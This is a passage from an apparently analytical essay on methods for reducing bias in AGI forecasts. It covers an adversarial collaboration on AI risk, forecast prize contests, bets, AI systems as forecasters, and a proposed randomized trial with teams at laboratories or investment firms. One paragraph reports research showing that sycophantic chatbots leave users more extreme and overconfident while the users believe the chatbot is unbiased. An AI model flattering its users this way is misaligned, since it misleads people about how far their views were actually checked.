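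| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, not anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and the project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't show how much of this small change came from the debate.

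Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on different starting points to explain why the gap remained. They don't think it was a misunderstanding, since both sides could summarise each other's best arguments. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether motives also played a part. One reader of that post made the untested argument that they did, because people who warn about AI would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates.

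The small changes in the sceptics' estimates aren't good evidence of stubbornness either. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and follows Bayes' rule can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a present estimate above 0.1%.

Like the tournament, this project provides little evidence about whether debate changes AGI timelines. The two sides nearly agreed on the chance of very capable AI by 2100, but two people who both put that chance at 90% could still have median dates of 2035 and 2075. The method might work better for disagreements about dates than for those about danger, because relevant results, such as new time-horizon measurements, come out every few months.

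### Saying in advance what would change your mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published an estimate that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. It defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as much as that would. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved this figure down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

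To meet these thresholds, an argument would need a likelihood ratio of 1/2.25 to move the estimate from 20% to 10%, or about 3.3 to move it to 45%. The larger prizes required ratios of about 1/8 or 12. The fund said that learning it was wrong would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, so these prizes may be the closest anyone has come to tying a written AGI forecast to spending.

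However, the fund would have decided whether an argument had changed its mind, and a biased judge could refuse to be persuaded. As a check, the fund planned to let a panel of superforecasters look for deserving entries it had passed over. But FTX went bankrupt within two months and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether the arrangement worked.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or on its dangers. The contest received 135 entries, Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that investors as a group don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The foundation also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which the foundation considered the best recent challenge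 to its own views on AI.

Open Philanthropy was willing to reward people who disagreed with it. But when a reader asked how much its views had changed, Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges "a ton". He gave no figures for their views before and after the contest, and the judges had rewarded essays partly for arguing clearly, even for conclusions the judges rejected.

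An outside event is a better trigger for changing a forecast or plan than an organisation's own sense of being persuaded. A company could write that if no AI reaches a certain time horizon by June, it will lower its probability of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 30% and postpone a data centre. Its staff could then see whether it did so. The company could still choose a time horizon it was sure AI would reach, so someone who expects slower progress should help to choose it.

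### Bets and public scores

A public score might help people notice a repeated mistake. Todd, for example, says he corrected two errors in his AI forecasts during 2025 and became more accurate. But this is one person's account of himself, and he was also learning about AI in other ways during that time. The AI Futures Project's published revisions show when its members changed their minds and why they think they did, but not whether publishing made them fairer.

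Bets may do more to make people honest than to make them unbiased. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues asked American Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics, such as how the economy had done under each party's presidents. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the gap between the parties' answers shrank by more than half. Many people had apparently been giving answers that favored their party instead of reporting what they believed. A bet could therefore expose an executive who announces a 60% chance of early AGI but privately believes 30%, while an executive who sincerely overestimates the chance would still take the bet.

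People who expect AGI to be a disaster have little use for winnings from a bet that pays out afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a bet that avoided this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

This makes the bet partly a loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% a year above inflation, the $200 he may have to repay after 13 years is worth about $155 at the start. He breaks even if

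(1 − *p*) × 155 = 100

where *p* is the probability that he won't have to repay because the world has ended, here about 35%. If he could borrow only at 5.5%, he would break even at a probability of about zero. Observers can't work out what he believes from the bet without knowing what else he could do with the money.

There appears to be no evidence that a bet or a public score has changed what any organisation spends on AI. Marcus and Brundage's bet may eventually show whether losing changes someone's mind, but its charity payments are tiny compared with an AI company's budget.

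### AI as a second opinion

An AI system has no career to protect and can answer in seconds, so it might be a useful check on human bias. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. People with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24–28% more accurately than people with a weaker chatbot that gave no numerical predictions.

The researchers built two versions of the stronger chatbot. One followed the habits of superforecasters, while the other was deliberately overconfident and ignored how often similar events had happened. Both helped by about the same amount, so the benefit may have come from extra information or from thinking for longer, not from better reasoning by the chatbot. The experiment also didn't test whether people became fairer to evidence they disliked.

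AI systems have since become much better forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

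Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published earlier in 2026, cited the professionals' large lead as a reason to doubt that AI equalled the best humans. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the question, and that lead came from comparisons made before the summer one. *Not So Fast* also objected that AI systems may partly repeat what human forecasters have already said. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger showed GPT-4.5 the current prices on prediction markets and found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

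Copying a good forecast is a sensible way to be accurate, but the copy adds no independent evidence. Suppose an investor gives early AGI a 30% chance, then sees an optimistic forecast on Metaculus. If the investor treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability rises to 46%. An AI then gives the same forecast. Counting this as new, equally strong evidence would raise the probability to 63%, but the probability should stay at 46% if the AI got its answer from Metaculus.

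AI can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances that came after its training data ended, GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, chose the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But it did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen (49%), and on average it dated advances 9.5 months too late. All six models dated advances too late on average, by 5 to 36 months.

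If models also date AGI too late, asking them for a date could lead people to expect it too late. But much of this error could come from how Wu and colleagues chose the events, because they could ask for dates only of advances that had already happened. Suppose 100 possible advances are equally likely to arrive at any time over the next four years, and an unbiased forecaster gives the midpoint, two years, for each. After one year, about 25 will have arrived, at an average of six months. Anyone who scores only those 25 will conclude that the forecaster was 18 months too late on average. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the study could include only advances from the following seven months. The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen don't have this particular problem, although stronger models have come out since.

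A chatbot that agrees too readily with its user can make bias worse. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased. An investor who asks a chatbot to explain why a new result means AGI will arrive by 2028 could therefore become more confident in that date and believe they had checked it.

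It would be fairer to leave out the investor's view and ask the chatbot how likely the result would be if AGI were close, and how likely it would be if AGI were far away. The company that built the chatbot may also have a stake in the answer, though Claude gave Amodei's coding forecast an F. None of these studies tested AI advice on people deciding how much to spend on AI.

### The missing trial

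To find out whether any method improves decisions about AGI, researchers would have to test it on teams that make such decisions, at AI laboratories or investment firms. They would randomly assign some teams to a procedure and let the others discuss the same evidence in their usual way for just as long. The procedure could combine the more promising methods by having team members judge each study's methods before seeing its results, consider how they would react to the opposite result, and hear from someone who sincerely disagrees.

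The researchers would first agree with all the teams on a definition of AGI and a date. Each person would then record a probability and a likelihood ratio for every possible result, and each team would record its spending plans. The researchers could commission new AI evaluations, keep the results sealed, and choose at random whether each team first saw the results that favoured early AGI or those against it. Every team would eventually see all the results.

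This design makes it possible to measure a double standard. For each result, the researchers would calculate

response = log(actual change in odds) / log(likelihood ratio stated in advance)

A team that reacts as it said it would scores 1. The biased reader in the earlier example, whose estimate rose from 30% to 46% but then fell only to 38%, would score 1 for the favourable result and 0.5 for the unfavourable one. A gap like this suggests that a team discounts unwelcome evidence. Teams may have good reasons to revise a ratio after reading the details, but these should be about equally common in both groups. If the procedure works, the gap should be smaller among the teams that used it.

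Researchers should measure spending as well as beliefs, including the computing power each team orders, the people it hires and the investments it makes over the following year. Plans should respond to strong evidence in either direction, so lower spending alone wouldn't count as success. The teams should also forecast questions that will be answered within the year, so that researchers can check whether the teams' forecasts became more accurate.

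The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers hope to detect. People in the same team influence each other, so five colleagues provide less information than five strangers. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

15.7 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) / (*m* × *d*²)

teams, where *m* is the number of people in a team and *r* is the correlation between teammates' results. The table assumes teams of five and a correlation of 0.2.

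| Effect of the procedure | Teams in each group | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 142 | 284 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 63 | 126 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 23 | 46 |

The detective game's lasting effect was slightly larger than the largest of these, but it was measured mostly on puzzles, so the effect on real decisions would probably be smaller. A single AI laboratory might struggle to supply even 46 suitable teams, and colleagues in different groups would talk to each other. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to keep their budgets secret, so an independent organisation would have to hold the data and have the right to publish any result.

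Investment firms would be easier to recruit. There are many more of them, they make separate decisions, and they regularly decide whether to invest in AI companies. A first trial could randomise firms before an AI company's next funding round and record how much each one offers.
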